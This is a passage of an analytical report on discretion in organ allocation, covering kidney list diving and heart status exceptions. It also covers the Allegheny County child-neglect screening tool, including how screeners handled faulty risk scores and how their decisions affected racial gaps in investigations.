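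OPTN has been slower to write a legal way to expedite kidneys. Under a draft in OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for May, a kidney of any quality would have counted as hard to place after six hours of cold time. The *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for August reports that OPTN's data committee had objected because the computer system could not establish how much cold time a kidney had accumulated when an OPO first offered it out of sequence. Auditors would therefore have been unable to check an OPO's claim that a kidney qualified. In September, OPTN's executive committee recommended extending a provision for time-limited trials of expedited placement to the end of 2026. OPTN (2025) specifies that its board would have to approve each trial and publish the protocol.

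By January 2026 a working group had drafted three proposals, according to minutes from OPTN (2026). The first was a definition of an offer that would require an electronic, time-stamped message tied to a specific patient. The second was a set of routine audits, and the third was an expedited pathway for difficult kidneys, with fixed entry criteria and time limits on decisions. The board also discussed letting several hospitals evaluate such a kidney at once while keeping the match run's order for the final choice, much as Ashlagi and Roth suggest. In April the working group's chair warned that carrying out the proposals would depend on technology and resources, according to OPTN (2026). The definition of an offer had not yet gone out for public comment when the board met in August, and a vote was expected in September, according to the agenda from OPTN (2026).

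The reduction so far has therefore come from scrutiny and reminders, while the rules have barely changed. The latest full-year figures for kidneys are 16.8% of transplants in the year to October 2025 (He and colleagues) and 18.5% at the median OPO in the year to November (HRSA). Both figures rely on bypass codes. An OPO under scrutiny could lower its rate by recording more open offers as refusals, without skipping fewer patients. HRSA has found altered responses, so some of the reduction could come from this practice, though nobody has estimated how much.

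## Transplant hospitals that skip their own patients or request higher priority

An OPO controls which hospitals receive an offer, but each hospital decides which of its own patients to accept it for. In list diving, a hospital declines a kidney for its higher-ranked patients and accepts it for a lower-ranked one, which leaves a series of refusals on the match run. In an exception request, a hospital asks for a heart patient to get higher priority than the written criteria allow. The exception takes effect before the match run is created, so the heart can go to the patient at the top of the list with no refusals on record.

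### Choosing among a hospital's own kidney patients

Federal rules let a hospital refuse a kidney for a patient without harming that patient's access to later offers. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, explain that hospitals are still expected to judge each offer on its merits for that patient, regardless of who comes next. If a hospital has patients at positions 3, 5, 8 and 12 on the list, it should accept the kidney for the first of them who would do well with it. Refusing it for the first three because the hospital already intends it for the fourth is called diving.

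A hospital that passes over its own top-ranked patient to give a kidney to a lower-ranked one, a practice called diving, usually risks losing the kidney, because another hospital's patient may be next in line. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 hospitals that didn't face this risk because they had no local competitor. From 2015 to 2019, these hospitals gave 68% of 4,668 local kidneys to someone other than their own top-ranked patient, typically the fourth in line. The figure was 76% among all US hospitals that transplanted kidneys from local donors in 2019, so competition doesn't seem to discourage the practice much. *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System* points out that hospitals need not tell patients about offers declined on their behalf, so the skipped patients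 may never find out.

In *The Art and Science of Kidney Transplant Offer Evaluation* (2023), the clinicians Reddy, Reyad and Allam defend list diving as a way to find suitable recipients when about a quarter of recovered kidneys go unused. There is also a medical argument for it, based on research by Schold and Meier-Kriesche that Gupta and colleagues cite. That research found that older and frailer patients do better with a lower-quality kidney soon, while younger and healthier ones gain from waiting for a good one. A hospital that declines a lower-quality kidney for a 35-year-old and accepts it for a 68-year-old may be helping both.

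The refusals partly fit this account. In the study by King and colleagues, hospitals cited the donor's age or the organ's quality in 65% of refusals, and in those cases the skipped patient usually had a longer expected survival than the eventual recipient. When hospitals gave other reasons, the skipped patient's expected survival was slightly shorter than the recipient's. The account explains refusals of the best kidneys less well. Only 44% of kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less went to the hospital's top-ranked patient. Hospitals cited age or quality for 40% of those refusals, even though they then transplanted the same kidneys into other patients.

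### Inferring a deliberate choice from response times

A count of everyone skipped includes patients who had a fever that day or could not be reached. To isolate the discretionary cases, Gupta and colleagues looked at when hospitals entered their responses. They first removed bypasses and open offers by OPOs, as well as transplants with an obvious reason for skipping people, such as those involving children or more than one organ. That left 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018.

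They called a transplant a "targeted placement" if it met three conditions:

- The hospital had responded for at least five eligible patients on the match run.
- For at least four patients ranked above the recipient, it had entered the same first response (a refusal or a provisional yes) at the same time.
- It had entered those responses at the same time as its response for the recipient, or later.

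The reasoning is that a hospital working down the list would answer for the higher-ranked patients first. If it accepts an organ for the patient at position 12 at 2:10 a.m. and declines it for four higher-ranked patients together at 2:15, it had probably already chosen the recipient.

By this test, 1,968 transplants (7.1%) were targeted, and 138 of 231 hospitals had performed at least one. That share is far below the 68% and 76% in the earlier study because the test is much stricter. It misses a hospital that skips only three people, for example, or one that refuses its patients one at a time.

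Even so, the test may flag some innocent cases. In 1,529 of the 1,968 cases, the hospital first entered a provisional yes for every patient, including the eventual recipient, and declined for the others later. It may have been keeping the offer open while it arranged the transplant it wanted. But a coordinator might also enter provisional yeses in bulk to hold the hospital's place, telephone the patients in order, and update the records after the operation. A timestamp shows when someone entered a response, which can be well after the surgeon decided. Targeted placements were also more common at night, which is as consistent with a shortage of staff or time as with a preference for particular patients.

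Gupta and colleagues checked part of this by removing patients whose refusal was attributed to illness, unavailability or a specific written reason. The number of targeted placements fell to 1,263, so more than a third of the placements originally labeled as targeted had depended on those patients. The survival results changed little, both in this check and when the minimum batch was three or five patients instead of four.

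### What recipients gained and skipped patients lost

Recipients of targeted kidneys had waited an average of 2.20 years, compared with 2.64 for other recipients. They were also older (59 versus 53), and their donors had a higher average KDPI (51% versus 42%). This roughly fits the matching that clinicians describe, in which older patients get lower-quality kidneys sooner.

Targeting didn't produce a measurable gain in survival. One year after the transplant, 93.9% of targeted recipients were alive with a working kidney, compared with 94.9% of the others, and the difference was not significant after Gupta and colleagues adjusted for donor and patient characteristics. The results at three and five years were similar. In a simulation where targeted recipients waited as long as comparable patients at the same hospital and got similar kidneys, their chance of surviving the year was also 93.9%.

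These results are weaker evidence against clinical judgment than they appear. Survival is so high in both groups that there is little room for improvement, and everyone in the comparison got a kidney. The simulation leaves out targeted recipients who might have died or become too ill for surgery if they had kept waiting, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Their main model, which allows for reasons that the records omit, could easily have missed a real effect because its standard error is about 12 times that of the simpler model. Even if survival is equal, recipients benefit from waiting five months less.

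About 15% of the patients in the data were in a refused batch at least once, and they were more likely than others to be Black and male. They had waited 1.64 years for their first offer, compared with 1.37 years for patients who were never in a refused batch. A hospital can skip a patient only after an offer arrives, so skipping cannot have delayed the first offer, although Gupta and colleagues present the difference as a delay caused by targeting. The total wait among patients who eventually got a kidney is a more relevant comparison. It was 3.20 years for skipped patients and 2.51 for the rest, though some of that gap probably exists because people who wait longer have more chances to be skipped.

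Skipped patients tended to get better kidneys later. The average KDPI was 57% for the kidneys they missed and 44% for the ones they received. But their one-year survival and kidney function were no better than those of other recipients. According to the model, 99.5% of skipped patients had missed at least one kidney that offered an equal or better chance of surviving the first year, on average 8.4 months before their transplant. This estimate relies on recorded characteristics, so it leaves out anything else the surgeon knew. The benefits of a better kidney may also appear mainly after the first year.

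The study of the 11 isolated hospitals raises a similar doubt without relying on a model. Among recipients whom their hospital had skipped at least once, the median KDPI was 59% for the first kidney offered, 47% for the one transplanted, and 28% for the best one offered along the way. Waiting seems to have led to better kidneys than the first ones offered, but many patients missed a better kidney than the one they got, unless those they missed had defects that the index omits.

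### Six urgency statuses for hearts

Heart transplant candidates are ranked mainly by urgency. Before October 2018 there were three tiers. HRSA describes the top one as mixing patients with very different risks of death, who were then ranked by waiting time. *Strategies for Expanding Donors Pool in Heart Transplantation* gives the example of a patient on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, who could share a tier with a stable patient on an implanted pump. The six statuses that replaced the tiers put the first patient in status 1 and the second in status 4. Most patients qualify for the highest statuses only if measurements show that their heart cannot pump enough blood.

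A hospital can request an exception for a heart patient who does not meet the criteria for statuses 1 to 4. Under the standard in OPTN's *Amend status extension requirements in adult heart allocation policy*, the patient's risk of death while waiting and potential to benefit must be similar to those of others at the requested status. A board of transplant professionals then votes on the request. Under the 2018 rules, the board comes from another region so that reviewers do not judge competitors for the same hearts. For example, OPTN's *Review boards* assigns region 1's requests to region 6 for the year to September 2026.

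The patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital submits the request, and keeps it during the review and any appeal. The usual justification is that someone close to death can't wait for a committee to decide.

*Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, by Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, found that the share of heart transplants performed under an exception rose from 10.0% to 32.3% after the reform. The reform was supposed to make exceptions rarer, since six statuses should fit patients better than three tiers. Exceptions accounted for more than 60% of adult status 1 assignments and more than 50% of status 2 assignments in data shown to OPTN's heart committee in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

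Finer categories may have caused some of the increase. The reform replaced a broad top tier with narrow categories and strict measurements, which leaves more patients just outside the category their doctors think they belong in. It also lowered the priority of stable patients with implanted pumps, who then made up a larger share of those transplanted under exceptions. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients' odds of being listed by exception also went from 0.38 times those of white patients before the reform to 1.28 times afterwards.

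### Hearts transplanted before the board votes

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers adults listed for a heart between October 2018 and May 2025. Hospitals requested exceptions for 11,508 of them, and the boards approved 96.9% of the requests. The typical request took three days to reach the board, and 3,007 patients (26.1%) received a heart before their request got there.

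The data do not include vote dates. If boards decided three days after receiving a request, the number transplanted before a decision would be 4,995, or 43%. That assumption is fairly generous to the boards, because the first reviewer alone has three days to vote. If that reviewer does not respond, an alternate gets four more days, and the full board votes only after that.

The boards later denied the requests of 174 patients who had received early transplants. Of the 86 who got their heart at status 2, half would otherwise have been in status 4 and more than a quarter in status 6. Ahn and colleagues could reconstruct the match run for 163 of the 174 hearts, and they estimated that the exceptions had moved those recipients ahead of 11,374 other candidates. Each heart could have gone to only one of those candidates, so the direct loss is closer to 163 transplants than to 11,374. Policy requires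 such cases to be reported to the heart committee, but there is no public record of whether anyone investigated them or penalised a hospital.

At the median hospital, 25.9% of heart candidates had an exception request, but the share ranged from 0% to 100% across hospitals. A range this wide suggests that a patient's priority depends partly on how readily the hospital requests exceptions, although small hospitals may account for some of the extremes and some hospitals treat unusual patients.

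Ahn and colleagues want boards to decide before the upgrade takes effect. They note that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill before their requests reached a board. But all the patients with pending requests already had the higher status, and many quickly got a heart, so the figure can't show how many would die while waiting at the lower status. A review lasting a day or two would probably add few deaths, though.

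### Were exception patients as sick?

If doctors know something that the criteria miss, exception patients should be about as likely to die on the waiting list as patients who met the criteria for the same status. Two studies can be used to check this. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) compared rates of death, or removal from the list for worsening health, among 17,116 patients. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution among status 1 and 2* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a risk score of up to 50 that draws on blood tests and the use of heart-support devices. The table gives death rates as multiples of the rate in status 6.

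| Status | Death rate, met criteria | Death rate, exception | Median risk score, met criteria | Median risk score, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 46 | 42 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 26 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 19 | 36 |

In statuses 1 and 2, exception patients were less sick than patients who met the criteria, but they died at a much higher rate than patients who met the criteria one status down. Status 1 exception patients, for example, died at about three times the rate of patients who met the criteria for status 2. Coemans and colleagues conclude that exceptions put these patients in roughly the right status. The risk scores support that conclusion for status 2 but not clearly for status 1, where exception patients had a median score of 45, about the same as the 46 for patients who met the criteria for status 2.

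Scores also varied widely around the averages. Fatma and colleagues found that 33% of status 1 exception patients scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the status 1 criteria. In status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. In both statuses, about one in nine exception patients scored below 20, near the median for patients who met the criteria for status 4. The boards approve about 97% of requests, so they are evidently not filtering out many of these cases.

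The score adds risk for patients on ECMO, which is also a main way to qualify for status 1, so patients who met the criteria will tend to score higher almost automatically. Although the two studies used different samples and measured ECMO use at different points, their figures for status 1 exception patients are very far apart, at 54% and 5%. If the lower figure reflects missing records, the scores of some exception patients are too low.

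The clinicians' case is strongest in statuses 3 and 4, where exception patients were sicker on both measures than the patients who met the criteria. In these statuses, doctors identified sick patients the formula had not captured. Fatma and colleagues mention several conditions for which risk is hard to predict, including congenital heart disease and dangerous heart rhythms.

Doctors may also request exceptions for patients who are not especially close to death but are hard to match. People with blood type O can receive hearts only from type O donors, very large patients need large hearts, and some patients have antibodies against most donors. These patients are at a disadvantage, but the standard for granting exceptions is urgency and benefit. A hospital that uses exceptions to make up for a patient's blood type changes the purpose of the ranking, even if the result seems fair.

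### Liver-cancer points, an exception that became a rule

An exception that comes up often can in practice become part of the algorithm, as one has in US liver allocation. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most liver patients by MELD, a score that uses blood tests to predict death within about three months. Many people with early liver cancer score low because the rest of the liver still works, yet the tumour may grow beyond the point where a transplant would cure them. Policy therefore gives extra priority to patients whose tumours fall within set limits on size and number, and requests that meet the standard conditions are approved automatically.

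The first written rule gave cancer patients too many points, which moved them ahead of others who were more likely to die, so OPTN soon reduced the points. It added a six-month wait in 2015, and in 2019 it set the usual score at three points below the median for recent liver recipients in the area. Such corrections are much easier when all cancer patients get the same number of points, because researchers can compare their death rate with that of other patients and adjust the number.

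Unusual liver cases still need human judgment. Since May 2019, a national board has reviewed requests for higher priority in these cases before any upgrade takes effect. According to a two-year monitoring report cited by Ahn and colleagues, decisions became faster and approval rates fell, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. Liver patients usually have more time than heart patients in status 1, but the result weakens the claim that reviewing requests before granting them must be slow.

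A national board with written guidance may not be enough to keep exceptions within that guidance. Since 2021, such a board has reviewed requests for higher priority for children who need heart transplants. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* (Harris, Bearl and Wright, 2025) found that only 55% of requests followed the board's guidance. The board approved 97% of those, but it also approved 85% of the rest.

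The 2018 heart reform also tried to replace some exceptions with rules, by giving patients with certain rare heart diseases a place in status 4. Golbus and colleagues report that 38 people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, were first listed by exception before the reform and 41 after it. Their share of all patients first listed by exception fell from 11.6% to 2.4% because exceptions for other patients multiplied. Without the new rule, the number with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy might have grown as well.

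According to OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025), the committee has discussed a national review board for adults and reviewing requests before patients are upgraded, and in December 2025 it was planning a project on exceptions. Fatma and colleagues suggest a simpler near-term change: rank patients who meet the criteria ahead of exception patients within the same status. That would fit the evidence for statuses 1 and 2, but in statuses 3 and 4 it would rank exception patients second even though they are the sicker group.

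## Child-neglect calls: do screeners catch wrong scores?

The boards that review heart exceptions approve almost every request, so their votes are little evidence of whether professionals can recognise a wrong ranking. A software fault at Allegheny County's child-neglect hotline allows a more direct test. From August 2016 to February 2019, it gave call screeners many wrong risk scores without their knowledge.

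### From the call to the investigation

When a teacher reports that a pupil keeps arriving hungry and unwashed, state staff first classify the report as abuse or neglect. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the county must investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, which made up 85% of the reports in the paper's data. The AFST plays a part only in decisions about neglect reports.

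A call screener writes down what the caller says and looks up the children and adults involved in a database that links child-welfare records with arrests and other county data. The screener then runs the AFST. The whole call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The screener can recommend closing the report, investigating it, or sending someone out to judge whether it needs an investigation. A supervisor reviews the recommendation. From 2010 to September 2019, the county investigated 44% of neglect reports.

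A different caseworker, based in a regional office, has 60 days to investigate by visiting the home and talking to teachers and relatives. The county may then close the case, offer or require services, or ask a court to remove the child. Investigators do not see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the screener. But screeners traditionally did not hear how their cases turned out, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes.

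### What the score predicts

For each child in the home, the AFST estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. It uses records of earlier neglect reports and child-welfare cases, contact with courts, jail and other county services, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input. The software converts each estimate to a score and shows the screener only the household's highest score, without reasons. That score may therefore belong to a sibling of the child the caller was worried about.

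The first version of the tool, which was in use for most of the time the fault lasted, also predicted whether someone would report the child again. It displayed the higher of the two predictions.

Screeners can look up everything the model uses, but each report involves hundreds of items, and nobody can weigh them all consistently in half an hour. The model's inputs don't include the caller's account, so the screener has to combine the model's summary of the family's past with what has just happened.

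### Two unequal defaults

A report meets the high-risk rule when a child's predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more. Later versions of the rule also require at least one child aged 16 or younger. The screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor approves closing it. A low-risk notice recommends closing the report, but a screener can send it for investigation without special approval. The low-risk rule once required a score below 11 and no child under 12, and it initially covered about 4% of reports. The county has since widened it to the scores and ages given earlier. Making it harder to close a high-risk report than to investigate a low-risk one makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse error.

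Staff override the high-risk default fairly often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated 66% of flagged reports from August 2016 to December 2017, an override rate of 34%. Cheng and Chouldechova's figures give a rate of 37% for December 2016 to July 2018, but the two periods overlap too much to show a trend. A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues implies a rate of only about 23% for the same months as their first study. The reanalysis also has a higher investigation rate for all reports (57%, against about 45% in the first study), so the two analyses evidently selected reports differently.

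### When the software showed the wrong score

When a call came in, the software queried county databases for facts about the family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier child-welfare cases could look as if it had none. A few of the differences between the displayed and recomputed scores do not come from errors. For example, the named perpetrator may change as a case develops, and rerunning the model then gives a new score even if the original was right.

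The reanalysis covers 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small, but they left the high-risk flag off 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 reports that should have had it. Only 41 reports had the flag by mistake.

The first study compared how screeners treated right and wrong scores:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
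| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | about 30% |
| All reports displayed with the high-risk flag | 66% |
| Reports displayed with the flag by mistake | 57% |

Investigators' decisions supported the screeners' choices in the first row. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Reports that deserved the high-risk flag were investigated at about the same rate whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

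Screeners clearly did not follow the scores blindly, but it is less clear whether they noticed when a score was wrong. The fault replaced records with zeros, so it could affect only families that had records, and families with mistakenly low scores tended to have long histories. A screener who read the history and ignored the score would also have investigated these families more often. That screener's decisions would suffer little from wrong scores but would also benefit little from correct ones.

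Before the tool arrived, the county investigated 58% of the reports that the model would have rated high-risk, and afterwards it investigated 71%. This increase is surprising because most of these reports never showed the high-risk flag. The reanalysis suggests two reasons: their displayed scores were usually still fairly high, and the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history. But the displayed score itself had a modest influence. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, each additional point raised a senior screener's chance of investigating by 0.8 percentage points, other things equal, or about 15 percentage points over the whole scale. The chance of investigating was about 12 percentage points higher when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct.

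The evidence is much weaker for overrides in the strict sense. A displayed score of 13 came with no recommendation, so there was nothing to override. The high-risk flag did come with a recommendation, but the contrast between 66% and 57% depends on very few mistaken flags. If there were 41, as in the reanalysis, the margin of error on the 57% would be about 15 points either way. There are even hints of automation bias in the reanalysis. Mistakenly flagged reports were investigated more often than similar unflagged reports, and those investigations led to services less often, though neither result met the study's threshold for statistical significance. It therefore remains unclear whether supervisors can tell a false alarm from a real one.

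Screeners also did little to correct scores that were too high but did not trigger a flag, treating them much like correct scores. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing danger than about investigating needlessly, and that overestimates may be harder to spot. That seems plausible, since an old case in the file is a concrete reason to distrust a low score, while a thin file is a weaker reason to distrust a high one.

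### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners coped with the fault because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, screeners would cope less well as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 11 senior screeners who had worked both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners who had started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff.

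Senior screeners, junior screeners and temporary staff all compensated for scores that were too low to about the same extent. Among reports without a high-risk flag, the investigation rate was higher when the score was too low, by 13.8 percentage points for senior screeners, 14.8 for juniors and 14.0 for temporary staff. These differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the study could have missed a gap of a few points. When a flagged report's score was too high, supervisors seemed more willing to close it if a senior screener had handled it, but again the groups did not differ significantly.

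Screeners who had never worked without the tool still used other information, which is mildly reassuring about staff turnover. They relied on the score slightly more than their senior colleagues, with each point adding about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of an investigation. The study compares patterns of decisions and does not measure whether anyone's decisions were better for children.

Seniority mattered more for the decision to investigate. At a typical score of 13, a junior screener was about six percentage points less likely to investigate than a senior one handling a similar report. For a senior screener, a difference of seven or eight points on the AFST scale changes the likelihood of investigating by the same amount. Supervisors say they sometimes give harder cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap if the difficulty isn't recorded.

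### What screeners know that the model does not

Transcripts from Colorado show how workers explain disagreeing with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded meetings in Douglas County, where teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see scores from a tool similar to the AFST. They were supposed to form a first view, look at the score and then make a final decision.

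The allegation itself was the most important information the workers had. In one case, a child had been hurt in an altercation with the mother. The team wanted to investigate regardless of the score, which one worker guessed would have been 1 if the family had no history. In another, the only item on record was a drink-driving charge, but a recent divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking. The workers thought the score was low because the model could not pick up the recent change.

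Workers' knowledge could also count against an investigation. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the old concerns. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, but the child was staying with a new step-parent. Workers also considered whether the caller was credible. They tended to trust doctors and police, and were more sceptical of divorcing parents.

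These are good reasons to depart from a score built on old records, but the workers applied them selectively. Eiermann and colleagues saw no case in which a team questioned a score that matched its own view. When a wrong score matches the team's view, nobody is likely to catch it. Workers also mistakenly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the Douglas County model did not use criminal records.

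In transcripts of 41 meetings held soon after the tool arrived, Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports where the score changed the decision. Both had high scores (16 and 20), and in both the team moved from closing the report to looking into it. The teams found middling scores useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the reasons they gave may differ from what drove their decisions. The transcripts also don't show whether the teams' decisions or the scores were right.

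### Accuracy and consistency after the tool arrived

Allegheny County commissioned an independent evaluation of the first version of the AFST. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince carried it out and reported in 2019 on the tool's effects on accuracy, workload, racial gaps and consistency. Grimon and Mills (2025) say in *Better Together?* that the evaluation's design was close to a before-and-after comparison and that its findings on children's welfare were less clear than those on racial gaps.

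Other before-and-after figures suggest that screeners made somewhat better choices after the tool arrived. In the first study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that investigators connected to an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. The county investigated about the same proportion of reports in both periods, so it does not seem to have improved these figures simply by being more selective. But the second increase is weak evidence of accuracy, because the tool steers attention towards families with a history, who are the most likely to have an existing case.

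Evidence on consistency is mixed. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between screeners after 2016, which suggests more uniform decisions. But the six-point difference between junior and senior screeners shows that decisions still varied a good deal. The junior screeners all started after the tool was introduced, so there is no earlier difference between the two groups for comparison.

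Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer errors of both kinds. The county closed fewer high-risk reports about children whom a court later removed, and it investigated fewer lower-risk reports about children who stayed at home. Vaithianathan, one of the three researchers, led the development of the tool, but that is no reason to doubt the counts. It is less clear whether removal is the right test of a screening decision.

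Removal from the home is a convenient outcome to measure because agencies record it reliably and it usually indicates serious concern. But it has the selective labels problem, because once the county closes a report, a court will usually remove the child only if someone reports the family again. If a child suffers at home and no one makes another report, the decision to close therefore counts as correct.

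Removal is also too strict a test of whether an investigation was worthwhile. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a similar model gives children who score 20 a 48% chance of removal, and those who score 15 a 14% chance. By this test, a supervisor who closed every report with a score of 20 without an investigation would be right slightly more than half the time. Hardly anyone would defend that policy, because an investigation can be worthwhile even if the child stays at home.

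### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by using hospital records. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and included 4,681 children. The software randomly showed or hid each household's score, and kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and reach a unanimous decision. They did not have to consult the score, but according to their notes they did in at least 73% of cases where it was available. Unlike Allegheny County, this county set no default for high or low scores.

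Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries from 30 days after the report onward, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial, but not the method of combining them. All six components were lower, though none of the individual differences was significant at the 5% level.

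Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, so the improvement did not come from more investigations. Having the score also did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from those children, but the shift disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow teams that did not use the tool.

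Having the score seems to have changed which children the teams chose for other reasons. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The investigators did not normally know the score, so they are unlikely to have simply looked harder. The children whose reports the teams closed also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

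Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. When the score was available, teams' discussion notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty, which also fits this explanation.

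However, word counts are a rough measure of attention. The score summarises the past, so a team might write "prior" more often because it was discussing the score. A model that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen the score did only slightly better than chance. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any displayed score, right or wrong, would have prompted workers to think harder about family history. The trial randomised access to the tool and never showed deliberately wrong scores, so it can't establish whether teams would have caught them.

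The trial by Grimon and Mills also cannot show whether the tool affected removals. They detected no change, but the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a change of 15%. The pandemic disrupted a trial of the Douglas County tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, leaving it too small to show whether children fared better.

The Colorado trial gives some indication of what happens when workers close a high-scoring report. When teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whose reports they closed later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, compared with only about 0.1 when teams could see it. The difference between the two conditions is suggestive (p = 0.070). Grimon and Mills conclude that a mandatory investigation rule for high scores, like Allegheny County's, would have added little once workers had the score. They also compared the teams with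 a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the rule, the teams did slightly better at preventing harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

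## Child-neglect calls: do overrides widen or narrow racial gaps?

About 13% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of its neglect reports involve a Black child. Two studies of how the county handles these reports seem to contradict each other. One found that the AFST alone would have produced a wide racial gap in investigations, which screeners reduced. The other found a wide gap in the screeners' own decisions, and that the AFST narrowed it.

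### Screeners compared with the tool alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and closing the other cases. They chose 15 because the software labelled scores of 15 or more high risk, and because the policy would have led to about as many investigations as screeners ordered. They used corrected scores in place of the faulty ones that screeners often saw.

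In April 2022 the county told the team that the data contained errors in identifying individual children, and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the comparison on the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, a gap of 18 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50% and 43%, a gap of 7 points.

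The new data also undermine the choice of 15 as the cut-off. Screeners investigated about 47% of these children, while the policy would have investigated 59%, so some of the policy's wider racial gap could come from the extra investigations. The 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues holds the number of investigations equal. The tool alone would then have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of other reports, compared with 62% and 53% for screeners. The tool's gap is still wider, at 15 points compared with 9 for screeners.

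Most of these disagreements are not overrides in the strict sense, because many scores came with no default. In the original data, screeners were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same recommendation. When the policy recommended an investigation, screeners did not investigate 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. When it recommended no investigation, they investigated 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. Screeners closed the reports of 22.3% of all Black children against the policy's recommendation, compared with 17.6% of white children. This gap does not show that they were more lenient towards Black families, because the policy recommended investigating a much larger share of Black children.

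The gap narrowed anyway because screeners disagreed with the policy so often. If they had rejected its recommendations at the same rates for both races, the original 20-point gap would have shrunk to about 5 points instead of 9. Deciding every case by coin toss would have closed the gap completely, so a narrower gap is not by itself evidence of good judgment.

The accuracy figures also don't establish whether the judgment was good. Cheng and colleagues first found the tool alone more accurate than screeners (51.0% against 46.5%), but on the new data screeners did slightly better (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. Both sets of figures count an investigation as correct if the child was later removed or soon reported again, and the screening decision can affect both outcomes.

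Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors in July 2021 suggest some reasons for the disagreements. Several thought the tool overscored families with long county records, which Black families are more likely to have. In one case the tool gave a score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the screener saw no point in investigating. Some caseworkers also allowed for biased reporting. One described a white teenager who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had never reported the family. Others said they ignored race, and a supervisor said the narrower gap was unintended.

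These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions. Before asking staff how they kept decisions fair, the researchers had also shown them figures on the racial gap, which may have prompted some of the answers.

### Screeners with the tool compared with screeners before it

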